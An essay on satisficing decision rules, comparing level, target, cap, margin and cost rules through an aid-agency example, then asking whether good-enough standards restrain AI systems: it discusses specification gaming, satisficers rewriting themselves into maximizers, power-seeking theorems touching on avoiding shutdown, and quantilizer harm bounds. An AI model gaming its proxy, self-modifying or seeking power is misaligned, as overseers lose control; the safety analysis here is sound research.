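The helicopter crew knew how many people each package would help, so "good enough" could only mean helping enough people. When outcomes are uncertain, the phrase becomes ambiguous. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, calls the terminology a mess because some writers use "satisficing" for any method of choice that accounts for limited resources, while others use it only for a search with a fixed aspiration level. At least five rules can be called satisficing. Below, V is the value of the outcome, *k* is the aspiration level and *d* is a margin that the agent picks.

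- The level rule accepts any act whose expected value reaches the level, EV(*a*) ≥ *k*. If no act does, it takes the best.
- The target rule chooses the act with the highest probability of reaching the level, P(V ≥ *k*).
- The cap rule chooses the act with the highest expected value after counting any outcome above the level as worth only *k*. It maximizes E[min(V, *k*)].
- The margin rule accepts any act whose expected value is within *d* of the highest available.
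- The cost rule maximizes expected value after subtracting the cost of the computing.

### Four projects and a level of 100

Suppose an aid agency sets its good-enough level at 100 people helped and has four projects to choose from. Project A will certainly help 99 people. B has an even chance of helping 200 and otherwise helps nobody. C will certainly help 100. D, a campaign to change a national policy, has a 1 percent chance of helping a million people and otherwise has no effect.

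| Project | Expected value | Chance of reaching 100 | Expected value capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 99 for certain | 99 | 0% | 99 |
| B: even chance of 200 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| C: 100 for certain | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| D: 1% chance of 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 |

When all four options are available, the target rule and the cap rule both choose C, and an agency that simply maximizes expected value chooses D. The level rule allows B, C or D. It rejects A, although A is certain to help 99 people and B has a 50% chance of helping nobody.

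Suppose C is no longer available. The target rule switches to B, because A has no chance of reaching 100. The cap rule switches to A, because it treats 99 as almost as good as 100. The level rule still allows B or D.

| Rule | With C | Without C | What the agency pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximizing | D | D | Expected value |
| Level rule | B, C or D | B or D | Enough expected value |
| Target rule | C | B | The best chance of reaching 100 |
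| Cap rule | C | A | Expected value up to 100 |
| Margin rule, margin of 5 | D | D | Expected value, give or take 5 |
| Cost rule, projects already evaluated | D | D | Expected value less the cost of computing |

The target rule makes sense when value jumps at the target. A bird that needs 100 units of food to survive the night should gamble on B, because 99 units are no more use to it than none. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, cite foraging studies in which animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to fall short of what they need, and reliable ones when they expect to have enough. The rule makes less sense for an agency helping people, because with a target of 100 it treats helping 99 people as no better than helping none.

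Simon's own rule for uncertain outcomes was stricter than any of these. As Byron explains it, the agent accepts an act only if every possible outcome is satisfactory, and needs no probabilities. Without C, no project passes, but A would pass if the agency lowered the level it counts as satisfactory to 99.

A rule that ignores probabilities can recommend bad bets, though. Byron imagines a bettor who would be satisfied to win more than $100, or to lose his $10 stake because he would at least have had a chance of winning, but who would not be satisfied if he didn't bet. By this rule, he should bet on a horse at 24 to 1. Byron calculates that the bet has a lower expected value than not betting, but only because the calculation counts the lost stake twice. If the stake is counted once, the two options have the same expected value. But the rule would still favor the bet if the horse had one chance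 in a million at the same odds.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

The target rule and the cap rule each maximize the expected value of some quantity. For the target rule, the quantity is 1 if the outcome reaches the level and 0 if it doesn't, as Li, Wang and Zhou (2025) note in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* when formalizing Simon's aspiration level. Its expected value is the probability of reaching the level.

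Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved a much more general result. In the standard theory, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, where utility is a number showing how strongly she prefers each outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi showed that she also chooses as if she were maximizing her chance of meeting a target, when she may be unsure what the target is. After rescaling utility to run from 0 to 1, the utility of an outcome *x* is the probability that *x* meets the target T:

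U(*x*) = P(*x* ≥ T)

This is less surprising given how decision theorists measure utility. To find a person's utility for an outcome *x*, they compare getting *x* for certain with a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and ask what chance of the best outcome would make the two equally attractive. If the answer is 70 percent, the utility of *x* is 0.7. Utilities measured this way are already probabilities, and Bordley and LiCalzi add an event to which those probabilities refer.

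Their result shows how three of the agency's rules are related. If the target is certain to be 100, the agency follows the target rule. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the agency follows the cap rule, because helping 60 people has a 60 percent chance of meeting the target and helping 100 or more is certain to meet it. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a million, project D has a 1 percent chance of meeting it and project A about a 0.01 percent chance, and the agency chooses as a plain maximizer would.

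Bordley and LiCalzi still treat maximizing as the guide to rational choice. They offer targets as a more natural way to talk about it, since many people aim to be "successful" without knowing exactly what income or how much leisure that takes. Restating maximizing in terms of targets requires the target to be independent of the outcome, and this fails for an investor who would want a higher return if inflation were high. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* also shows that some utility functions don't correspond to any set of targets when a choice involves several attributes, such as a hotel's price, distance, star rating and breakfast.

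Simon's satisficer raises her target when she sees a promising option, but sometimes this doesn't change whether she accepts it. Suppose her target is 100, she is offered 140, and she raises the target halfway, to 120. The offer still meets the target, as any offer above 100 would, because a target that moves only part of the way towards an offer stays below it.

### What the level rule does to a coin toss

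The level rule does not fit into this family because it violates the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y should still prefer X when a lottery replaces both options with the same third thing, Z, with the same probability. If she is indifferent between X and Y, she should stay indifferent. The rationale is that her chance of getting Z is the same whichever option she picks, so Z gives her no reason to change her mind.

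With the level still at 100, the level rule accepts both a certain 1,000 and a certain 100. If each is mixed with an even chance of nothing, their expected values fall to 500 and 50, so only the first is acceptable. Applying the same lottery to both options therefore breaks the tie between them.

The cap rule passes this test. Both options have a capped value of 100 before the mixing and 50 after it, so they remain tied. This holds for any options, because the capped value of a mixture is the average of the capped values of its parts:

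C(*p*X + (1 − *p*)Z) = *p*C(X) + (1 − *p*)C(Z)

The term for Z is the same whether X or Y is in the mixture, so it can't affect the comparison. This holds for both the target rule and plain expected value.

A defender of the level rule can reply that accepting two options doesn't mean being indifferent between them. One can rank 1,000 above 100 and still think either is allowed. This defends the ranking but not the permissions. Suppose an agency gets funds only if a coin lands heads, and its coordinator would then choose between a plan that helps 1,000 people and one that helps 100. If she chooses after the coin lands heads, either plan is permissible. If she has to commit beforehand, the smaller plan has an expected value of only 50, which is below the level, so it is impermissible. The plans and the coin are the same in both cases, and her choice only matters if the coin lands heads, so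 it is hard to see why the timing should make a difference. She could use a level of 50 for choices made before the toss, but then she would need a new level for every stage of every decision.

Breaking the axiom doesn't prove that the level rule is irrational, because some philosophers and economists reject the axiom. The best-known evidence against it comes from choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953:

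1. A million dollars for certain, or a 10 percent chance of 5 million, an 89 percent chance of 1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
2. An 11 percent chance of 1 million, or a 10 percent chance of 5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second. The two choices differ only in what both options pay with 89 percent probability, which is a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so this pattern violates independence. Michael Weber argues in *Satisficing: The Rationality of Preferring What is Good Enough* that no expected-utility maximizer could have these preferences, so we must understand them as satisficing.

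The level rule does allow these preferences. With a level of 1 million, both options in the first choice are good enough, so she may take the certain million. In the second, neither option reaches the level, so she takes the better one, the chance of 5 million. A fixed target or cap of 1 million does not allow these preferences, because it favours the certain million in the first choice and the 11 percent chance in the second. LiCalzi explains the pattern with targets only by letting them depend on the context. Weber's "must" is too strong, because Weatherson mentions theories by John Quiggin and Lara Buchak that can explain the preferences without any idea of good enough. On these theories, a rational agent can be sensitive to risk in ways that expected utility doesn't allow.

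### A new option can spoil an old one

Hurka separates absolute standards, such as the level rule, from comparative ones, which depend on how close an option is to the best available. Comparative standards are unstable in a different way. Suppose anything worth at least 90 percent of the best option is good enough. If the options are worth 100, 95 and 92, the standard is 90 and all three pass. Adding an option worth 104 raises the standard to 93.6, so the option worth 92 fails while the one worth 95 still passes. The agent is then no longer free to choose the option worth 92, even if she doesn't choose the new one.

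A fixed margin has the same problem. Suppose an option is good enough if its expected value is within 10 of the best. When a new option raises the best from 100 to 104, the standard rises from 90 to 94, and an option worth 92 is no longer good enough. Both kinds of standard also violate the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change how they compare. With a margin of 10, an option worth 85 is not good enough when the best is worth 100. But if each option has only a 50% chance of being realized, with nothing otherwise, the expected values are 42.5 and 50, and the first is good enough.

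The change may seem reasonable, since choosing 92 gives up 12 instead of 8. This defence is fair if the standard measures how much the agent is losing, but less convincing if 92 was supposed to be good enough in its own right. Comparative standards also allow a sequence of choices that is hard to defend as a whole. An agent holding 104 may swap it for 94, then 94 for 85, then 85 for 77, because each option is worth just over 90 percent of the one before. She ends up with 77, which she could not have chosen over 104 directly. An absolute standard of 90 would have stopped her at 94.

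If the standard is an absolute level, such as 100, adding or removing options doesn't change whether the others meet it. If the level falls between the values of the best and second-best options, only the best passes, and the rule gives the same result as maximizing. Shinriki and colleagues call the midpoint between those two values the optimal level in their simulations of learning. That midpoint doesn't help an agent who is short of compute, because she would have to know the values of the two best options to set it.

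### What saving computation leaves unchanged

The cost rule is the only one of the five whose purpose is to save computation. Weatherson's shopper David, choosing a can of chickpeas, is in a similar position to Thorstad's vinegar shopper. The cans almost never have exactly equal expected value, because a faded label or a tiny dent might matter one time in a million, but finding the best one isn't worth the effort. He does better to take the nearest can that isn't visibly damaged.

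Weatherson argues that anyone who accepts expected value should also take limited computation into account. Consequentialists turned from actual to expected value because agents lack information. He borrows a thought experiment from the economist John Conlisk about Martian economists who, unlike ours, model agents who know every observable fact but can't always work out what follows. A Martian might dismiss missing information as an ad hoc complication, and object that an agent who lacks information will also lack information about how to cope with that, and so on without end. Human economists make the same complaint about limited computation. If we think the Martians are wrong to ignore one limit, we need a reason for ignoring the other. This is a good argument for counting both, although it doesn't show how an agent should find the best method for someone with her limits.

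The margin rule can serve the same purpose when the margin reflects the effort that further comparison would take. David can treat all the undamaged cans as equally good because the differences between them are too small to be worth measuring. Used this way, the rule approximates maximizing with little computation. Someone who uses either the margin rule or the level rule to justify taking a can she already knows is worse than another has adopted a standard other than maximizing.

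An agent who satisfices to save computation therefore still wants expected value to be as high as possible, and she accepts the least comfortable consequence of wanting that. She prefers project D, which will probably help nobody, to helping 9,999 people for certain. She would value D just as much if its chance of success were a thousand times smaller and its prize a thousand times larger. Philosophers call this attitude fanaticism when it extends to accepting any sacrifice for any chance, however small, of a large enough gain.

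An agency that maximizes expected value can end up searching for long shots even when it counts the resources that computation uses. Suppose the agency has found project C and can evaluate further projects, each time using resources that would have helped five people. It thinks that one project in a thousand is like D and that the rest are no better than C. Another evaluation has an expected gain of 0.001 × (10,000 − 100) = 9.9 people helped, so the agency should keep looking. On average it will evaluate a thousand projects, giving up help for 5,000 people, to find one with a 99 percent chance of achieving nothing. If only one project in three thousand were like D, the expected gain would be 3.3 and the agency should stop at C. Counting the resources used in computation may keep the agency from finding a long shot, but it gives the agency no reason to reject one it has already found.

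A cap does give her a reason, because with outcomes capped at 100, D is worth only 1. But the cap also changes what the agency is trying to achieve, and this affects more than long shots. The agency would now choose C over a 99.9 percent chance of helping a million people, because that chance is worth only 99.9 under the cap. The choice also depends on where the agency sets the cap. If C is unavailable, a cap below 198 favours A, a cap between 198 and 10,000 favours B, and a higher one favours D.

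A consequentialist can defend a cap on value if further help has no value beyond it, as when a project gives out blankets and only 100 people are cold. Otherwise she has to say that helping a 101st person in need is worth nothing, and limited computation doesn't support that claim. She may have other reasons for a cap, such as distrust of her own estimates of tiny probabilities or a belief that any theory with fanatical results must be wrong, but these would also apply to an agent with unlimited compute.

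### Dreier's defence of ethical satisficing

If rules that look like satisficing can turn out to be forms of maximizing, we might wonder whether settling for less is ever rational. Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, argues that satisficing makes sense in ethics but not in rational choice generally.

He thinks both kinds of satisficing face the same threat. To say that someone settles for less good than she could have, we need to know what "good" means independently of what she should aim for. If the good is simply whatever she should aim for, then aiming for less of it makes no sense.

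Dreier begins the case against rational satisficing with Hannah, who is selling her house. She decides to accept the first bid above 200,000 dollars because she can't wait indefinitely, and takes an offer of 205,000 on the first day. Dreier says examples like this have never struck him as rational satisficing, since a maximizer can easily explain them. A real case would require Hannah to take the lower price even when nothing counted against the higher one. But in decision theory, utility comes from preference. As Metapsychology's review of the argument explains, if she prefers the lower price, it has the higher utility, so she hasn't failed to maximize.

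This argument depends on what utility is. If utility only summarizes preferences, then "rational people maximize utility" does not constrain any single choice, because we can always assign the numbers afterwards. *We Are Optimizers* does this with an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera and could have been happier in Rome but was content where she was. It assigns 12 units to each remaining day in Rome and 10 to each on the Riviera. With seven days left, one lost to travel and 2 units deducted for the hassle, Rome comes to 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, the same as staying. Staying is therefore optimal, but it would have been a mistake if the hassle had been one unit less. Nothing in the story fixes these numbers, so the calculation shows only that she could have been maximizing. The theory has substantial content when it constrains several choices together,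 as the independence axiom does.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the theorems linking preferences to utilities can neither tell us what utilities are nor justify maximizing them. If they are right, a defender of Slote can measure an agent's good by something other than her preferences, such as pleasure or health, and say that she knowingly accepts less of it. That answers the charge that rational satisficing makes no sense, but satisficing still has to seem reasonable. A reviewer in *Metapsychology* imagines Kate, who prizes geographical knowledge, choosing between a pill that contains 12 units of it and one that contains 6. Taking the 6-unit pill seems pointless, even if we call the choice moderate.

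Ethical satisficing faces a version of the same problem, which Dreier takes from Philippa Foot. She doubted that we understand "the best state of affairs" apart from what morality already tells us to aim for. Dreier thinks ethics can escape the problem because common-sense morality recognizes supererogation, and so contains two points of view. A saint aims for the best, and her aims give us a ranking of outcomes, but a dutiful person has to do only what duty requires, which may be less. We can therefore say without contradiction that the dutiful person did less good than she could have and still acted rightly. Rationality has no second point of view of this kind, because being rational means responding to whatever reasons one has.

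The argument allows a moral standard below the best, but it doesn't establish where that standard should be. An act consequentialist would also have to explain in terms of consequences why the dutiful person may stop where she does. Metapsychology's reviewer doubts that the word "satisficing" adds anything here to the ordinary distinction between what is right and what goes beyond duty.

Mark van Roojen argues in *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought* that settling for a good-enough option can be rational even when it doesn't help maximize value overall, if some reasons for action have nothing to do with maximizing value. His defence depends on rejecting consequentialism, so a satisficing consequentialist can't use it.

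Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, defends satisficing without relying on ethics. Like Dreier, he thinks it obviously irrational, other things being equal, to take 150,000 dollars for a house from a buyer who has also offered 160,000 in writing. But he argues that decision theory assumes a complete ranking of options, and few of our aims provide one. For example, Mary wants to run a marathon but has no particular race or finishing time in mind, and she will pursue this aim through many separate acts over months, among other activities. No single way of dividing her time between training and the rest of her life is best for this aim, so she can't maximize and must settle for training enough. This is a plausible account of how people pursue long projects, but it would not help Hannah choose between two written offers, or the agency choose among its four projects, because those options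 are completely ranked.

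## Does a good-enough standard restrain an AI system as its compute grows?

Designers of AI systems can seldom write down everything they care about, so they usually give a system a proxy, a simpler measure they hope tracks what they want. An agent that maximizes the proxy may do something nobody intended. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples. In the racing game Coastrunners, an agent trained to score points kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the course. Simulated creatures evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over. Some AI safety researchers therefore want agents that stop once a result is good enough.

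Whether a good-enough standard restrains an AI system as its compute grows depends on why the system stops searching. An agent that stops only to save compute has the same objective as a maximizer, so as its hardware improves, its standard rises and its choices move closer to the maximum of its proxy objective. An agent with a capped objective gains nothing from exceeding the cap, however much compute it has.

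Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical version of the worry about proxies. In their model, a designer conveys limited information about her preferences, and an agent that understands its environment maximizes a proxy built from that information. For example, an untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximized a randomly chosen reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, probably with catastrophic results. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed proxy that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

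A shortage of compute is one such limit, but the designer didn't choose it and it weakens as computers improve. A cap doesn't automatically solve the problem either. If V is the proxy, min(V, *k*) is also a fixed function of outcomes, so an agent that maximizes its expected value fits the same model. In that model, however, the proxy depends only on the designer's preferences, not on what she knows about the environment. A designer who sets *k* at a level she knows people reach by ordinary means is in a better position than the model allows.

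### Can a modest agent stay modest?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficing agent may not remain one. His agent follows the level rule. If it values paperclips and its level is an expected value of 9, it can stop once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. But suppose it can rewrite its own program. A maximizer's choices always have at least as high an expected value as a satisficer's, so if the agent can reach 9 by some complicated strategy, it can also reach 9 by turning itself into a maximizer, which would then choose the strategy. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily modify itself.

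The title overstates the conclusion, because the level rule only permits the agent to become a maximizer. Whether it does depends on which acceptable act it finds first, or how it breaks ties. But the rule gives it no reason to refuse, and Armstrong thinks satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless there are very good criteria to rule out their becoming maximizers.

A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which the level rule requires a satisficer to become a maximizer. Sally, whose level is 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected value is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her level. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9,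 which meets it. The same weakness made the aid coordinator's permissions depend on whether she chose before or after a coin toss.

Another commenter suggested capping the value of outcomes instead, so that the agent maximizes E[min(paperclips, 9)]. Such an agent has a reason not to become an uncapped maximizer. Offered 20 paperclips for certain or a 90 percent chance of an astronomical number, an uncapped maximizer would gamble. With the cap, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the certain 20 are worth 9, so the capped agent would expect a lower value if it let an uncapped maximizer choose. Armstrong's post had already described such agents as maximizers with a bounded utility function and suggested that they would obsessively count the paperclips they had.

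The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed that worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it always has a reason to check again. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the AI is 99 percent sure. A check that reduces its doubt to 0.1 percent is worth 0.009, and one that reduces it to 0.01 percent is worth another 0.0009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If the AI's objective doesn't penalize using more computers, electricity or land, every further check is worthwhile.

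Subtracting the cost of computing from the objective would make the AI stop, but it would stop later as computing became cheaper, and it would ignore any costs the designer forgot to include. Telling the AI that 99 percent certainty is good enough allows it to stop but does not require it to, which is the same problem Armstrong raised.

### Which decision rules tend to seek power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result that counts against the hope that an agent that picks any acceptable option, instead of the best, would seldom pick an extreme one. Seeking power here means, roughly, moving to positions from which many different outcomes remain possible.

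Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible sets of goals. The satisficers in the table accept anything worth at least 3. The rule in the last column is not part of their example.

| Value of being killed | Chance a maximizer survives | Chance a satisficer survives if it picks at random from acceptable outcomes | Chance a satisficer survives if it considers the ghost first |
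|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over the six sets of goals | 67% | 67% | 33% |

On average, the random satisficer survives as often as the maximizer. Both agents pick each outcome equally often when we average over every way of assigning the values to the outcomes, and two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

The general theorem has three main conditions:

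1. The agent chooses from a finite set of options, each a lottery over finitely many outcomes.
2. One group of options contains *n* copies of another. This means that swapping outcomes turns the smaller group into *n* different parts of the larger one, and that the swaps leave the whole set of options unchanged.
3. The agent's choice depends only on the expected values of its options.

Then, if the values of any utility function are shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way, at least *n* times as many of the resulting functions favour the larger group as favour the smaller. The result holds for maximizing, minimizing, taking the best of several random draws, and picking at random from everything above a threshold.

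This is a claim about most rearrangements of a goal, and designers don't choose goals by rearranging values at random. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. The results need not worry us if the agent's interests match ours, or if changing its goal wouldn't redirect its choices in the way the results require.

The last column shows why the third condition matters. Simon's satisficer examines options in some order, so its choice depends on more than their expected values. In Pac-Man, considering the ghost first is foolish. But suppose the smaller group contains the outcomes in which people can still switch an AI off. An agent that considers those first, and takes the first that is good enough, would be much safer than the theorem might suggest, because its search order and threshold together would restrain it.

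Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that more capable learning algorithms are easier to redirect towards power. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no reward can make it seek the wider range of outcomes outside. On their view, present systems pose little danger of this kind because they can't yet carry out the necessary plans, but more compute could change that.

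### Sampling from a trusted distribution

An agent's habits can restrain it if they come from a source that people trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes a design of this kind by Jessica Taylor, called a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution of acts, such as those a human would perform, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the acts by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth.

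Write D(*a*) for the probability of act *a* under the trusted distribution. Discarding everything outside the top fraction *q* makes each remaining act 1/*q* times as likely as before (an act on the boundary may gain less). So the quantilizer's probability of choosing any act, Q(*a*), is at most D(*a*)/*q*. If each act does some amount of harm *h*(*a*), which is never negative, then

Σ Q(*a*) × *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ D(*a*) × *h*(*a*)

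The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. The proof doesn't use the ranking, so the bound holds however badly the proxy measures what people want.

Suppose a relief agency has an AI that draws up plans as the agency's dispatchers would. One plan in 100,000 would block the only road to a hospital and leave 10,000 people without care, so the expected harm is 0.1 people per plan. The expected harm is at most 1 person for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 10 for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the disastrous plan scores highest on the agency's proxy, a maximizer will always choose it.

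MIRI points out that this also helps with Armstrong's objection, because building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If human dispatchers would almost never hand their work to a maximizing machine, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most ten times as often, which is still almost never. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers only if they start from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely. A distribution based on what people do could be very far from uniform.

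### The best of *n* samples

An agent with limited compute often generates several candidates and takes the best. If it draws *n* candidates independently from the trusted distribution, it can choose act *a* only if *a* is among them, which has probability at most *n* × D(*a*). Its expected harm is therefore at most *n* times that of the trusted distribution. Taking the best of ten has the same bound as a 0.1-quantilizer, but the bound loosens as more compute lets the agent draw more samples.

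The agent can use extra compute without loosening the bound if it draws *n* candidates and picks one at random from the best tenth. Each of the *n* candidates then has at most a 10/*n* chance of being chosen, so the expected harm is at most ten times the trusted level, whatever *n* is. The table applies both methods to the agency's plans, assuming that the disastrous plan always scores highest.

| Candidates drawn | Chance of disaster, taking the best | Chance of disaster, picking at random from the best tenth |
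|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 0.01% |

The agency gets lower-scoring plans in exchange for this safety. If plans' scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 plans scores about 0.999 on average, while a random choice from the best tenth scores about 0.95. More compute won't raise that 0.95 much.

An agent that draws candidates from the trusted distribution and accepts the first to reach a fixed level is also a kind of quantilizer, because its choice has the same probabilities as a random draw from the acts that pass. If a share *q* of the candidates pass, the agent examines 1/*q* candidates on average, and its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of a single draw from the trusted distribution.

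Cheaper compute loosens the bound on a computational satisficer. If looks become a hundred times cheaper, the bound for the evenly spread values rises from 5 to 50 times the trusted level, in line with the average number of looks. For the Pareto values, it rises from 2,500 to 25 million times the trusted level, which offers no protection. If a designer sets the good-enough level for some other reason and keeps it fixed, the bound doesn't change.

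The designer still has to choose the good-enough level, or *q* for a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the quantilizer's choice to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, but asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or select an acceptable level of risk. The designer can't base the level or *q* on how much compute further thinking would take, because the restraint would then depend on compute again.

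### What the bounds assume

The bounds are useful only if plans drawn from the trusted distribution do little harm on average. If the dispatchers' plans already did as much harm as the agency could tolerate, a tenfold increase would be unacceptable.

The proof also assumed that harm is never negative. Carey drops this assumption and lets the unmeasured effects of an act be good as well as bad. If they can be bad without limit but good only up to a limit, a quantilizer has the best guarantee available. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitating the trusted distribution has any guarantee. Suppose one trusted plan in ten does 90 units of unmeasured harm, another one in ten does 90 units of unmeasured good, and the rest do neither. The average effect is zero, but if the harmful plans score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer will always choose one of them.

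Another assumption is that more compute changes only how many candidates the agent examines. If the agency replaces its plan generator with a more capable one, the candidates come from a new distribution, and the dispatchers' good record is no longer much evidence about that distribution.

The bound is also weaker for a series of choices. If an agent quantilizes with *q* = 0.1 on each of ten days, each day's act is at most ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, but a particular sequence of ten acts can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. A plan can therefore be very unusual as a whole even if each step looks ordinary. Quantilizing over complete ten-day plans keeps the factor at ten, but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when the usual acts tend to have very high or very low expected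 utility.

Carey's 2019 experiments gave mixed results. The agents learned from recorded human play in three simulated tasks, with 901 attempts at driving a car between two hills, 3,835 at making a one-legged robot hop, and 380 games of video pinball. In each task, the agents tried to raise a measure that differed from the true score. For the hopper, the measure was how far the robot leaned forward, and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on the true score in all three tasks, but only the 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping task did substantially better than simple imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

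Only pinball met the theoretical guarantee's condition that the unmeasured effect could only be bad, yet quantilizers did best at hopping. Carey notes that the guarantees didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers had only a sample of human play and imitated it imperfectly. We can also learn little about agents that can make long plans from a few people's demonstrations of simple games.

### Aiming at a range of outcomes

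Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several colleagues have worked on agents that have nothing to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tracks several quantities and has to bring their expected totals within a given range, called an aspiration set. The paper's example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score.

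At each step the agent picks an act and works out what it will need from the steps that follow. Suppose it needs ten apples and visits a stall that has eight apples half the time and otherwise none. It can aim to buy two more later if the stall has apples and ten later if it doesn't. The algorithm calculates in advance a range of totals that the agent can certainly achieve, and shifts or shrinks later targets to stay within that range. Dima and colleagues prove that an agent that starts with an achievable target will meet it. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. Many courses of action usually meet the target, so the agent can use additional safety criteria to choose a more conservative one.

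This design avoids much of Armstrong's and Bostrom's criticism. An agent that turned itself into a fruit maximizer would buy too much and miss the target. Once an agent's plan has an expected total of ten, it has done what the instruction requires, so it gains nothing by checking repeatedly. More compute could help it find a safer plan but wouldn't give it a reason to buy an eleventh apple.

However, only the expected totals matter, so an even chance of buying twenty apples or none also meets the target of ten. The safety criteria would have to rule out such gambles. The guarantee also assumes that the agent has a correct model of its environment, with finitely many situations and no way of returning to one it has left. An assistant working on the open internet has no such model. A range for apples, oranges and euros doesn't limit harm to anything else, so the agent's restraint there also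 depends on the safety criteria.

### Thresholds in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models while they generate text, without retraining them. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one objective and requires other criteria to reach a threshold. For example, a developer might ask for the most helpful answer whose harmlessness score is high enough. The researchers tested the method in three set-ups with different preferences and derived bounds on how far it can fall short of the best result. They left open whether it reduces reward overoptimization, in which a system raises its measured reward at the expense of what the reward is meant to measure.

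The method may not restrain a system as its compute grows, because the main objective has no threshold. Suppose a system generates *n* draft answers, discards those that fail on harmlessness, and returns the most helpful of the rest. Because it returns one of its drafts, its expected harm is at most *n* times that of an ordinary draft, and this bound rises as more compute lets it generate more drafts. A larger search is also more likely to turn up an answer that is harmful but has a good harmlessness score. If the developer also set a threshold for helpfulness, and the system returned the first draft that met both, the bound would depend only on the share of drafts that pass. If one in twenty passed, the expected harm would be at most twenty times that of an ordinary draft, however many drafts the system could generate.
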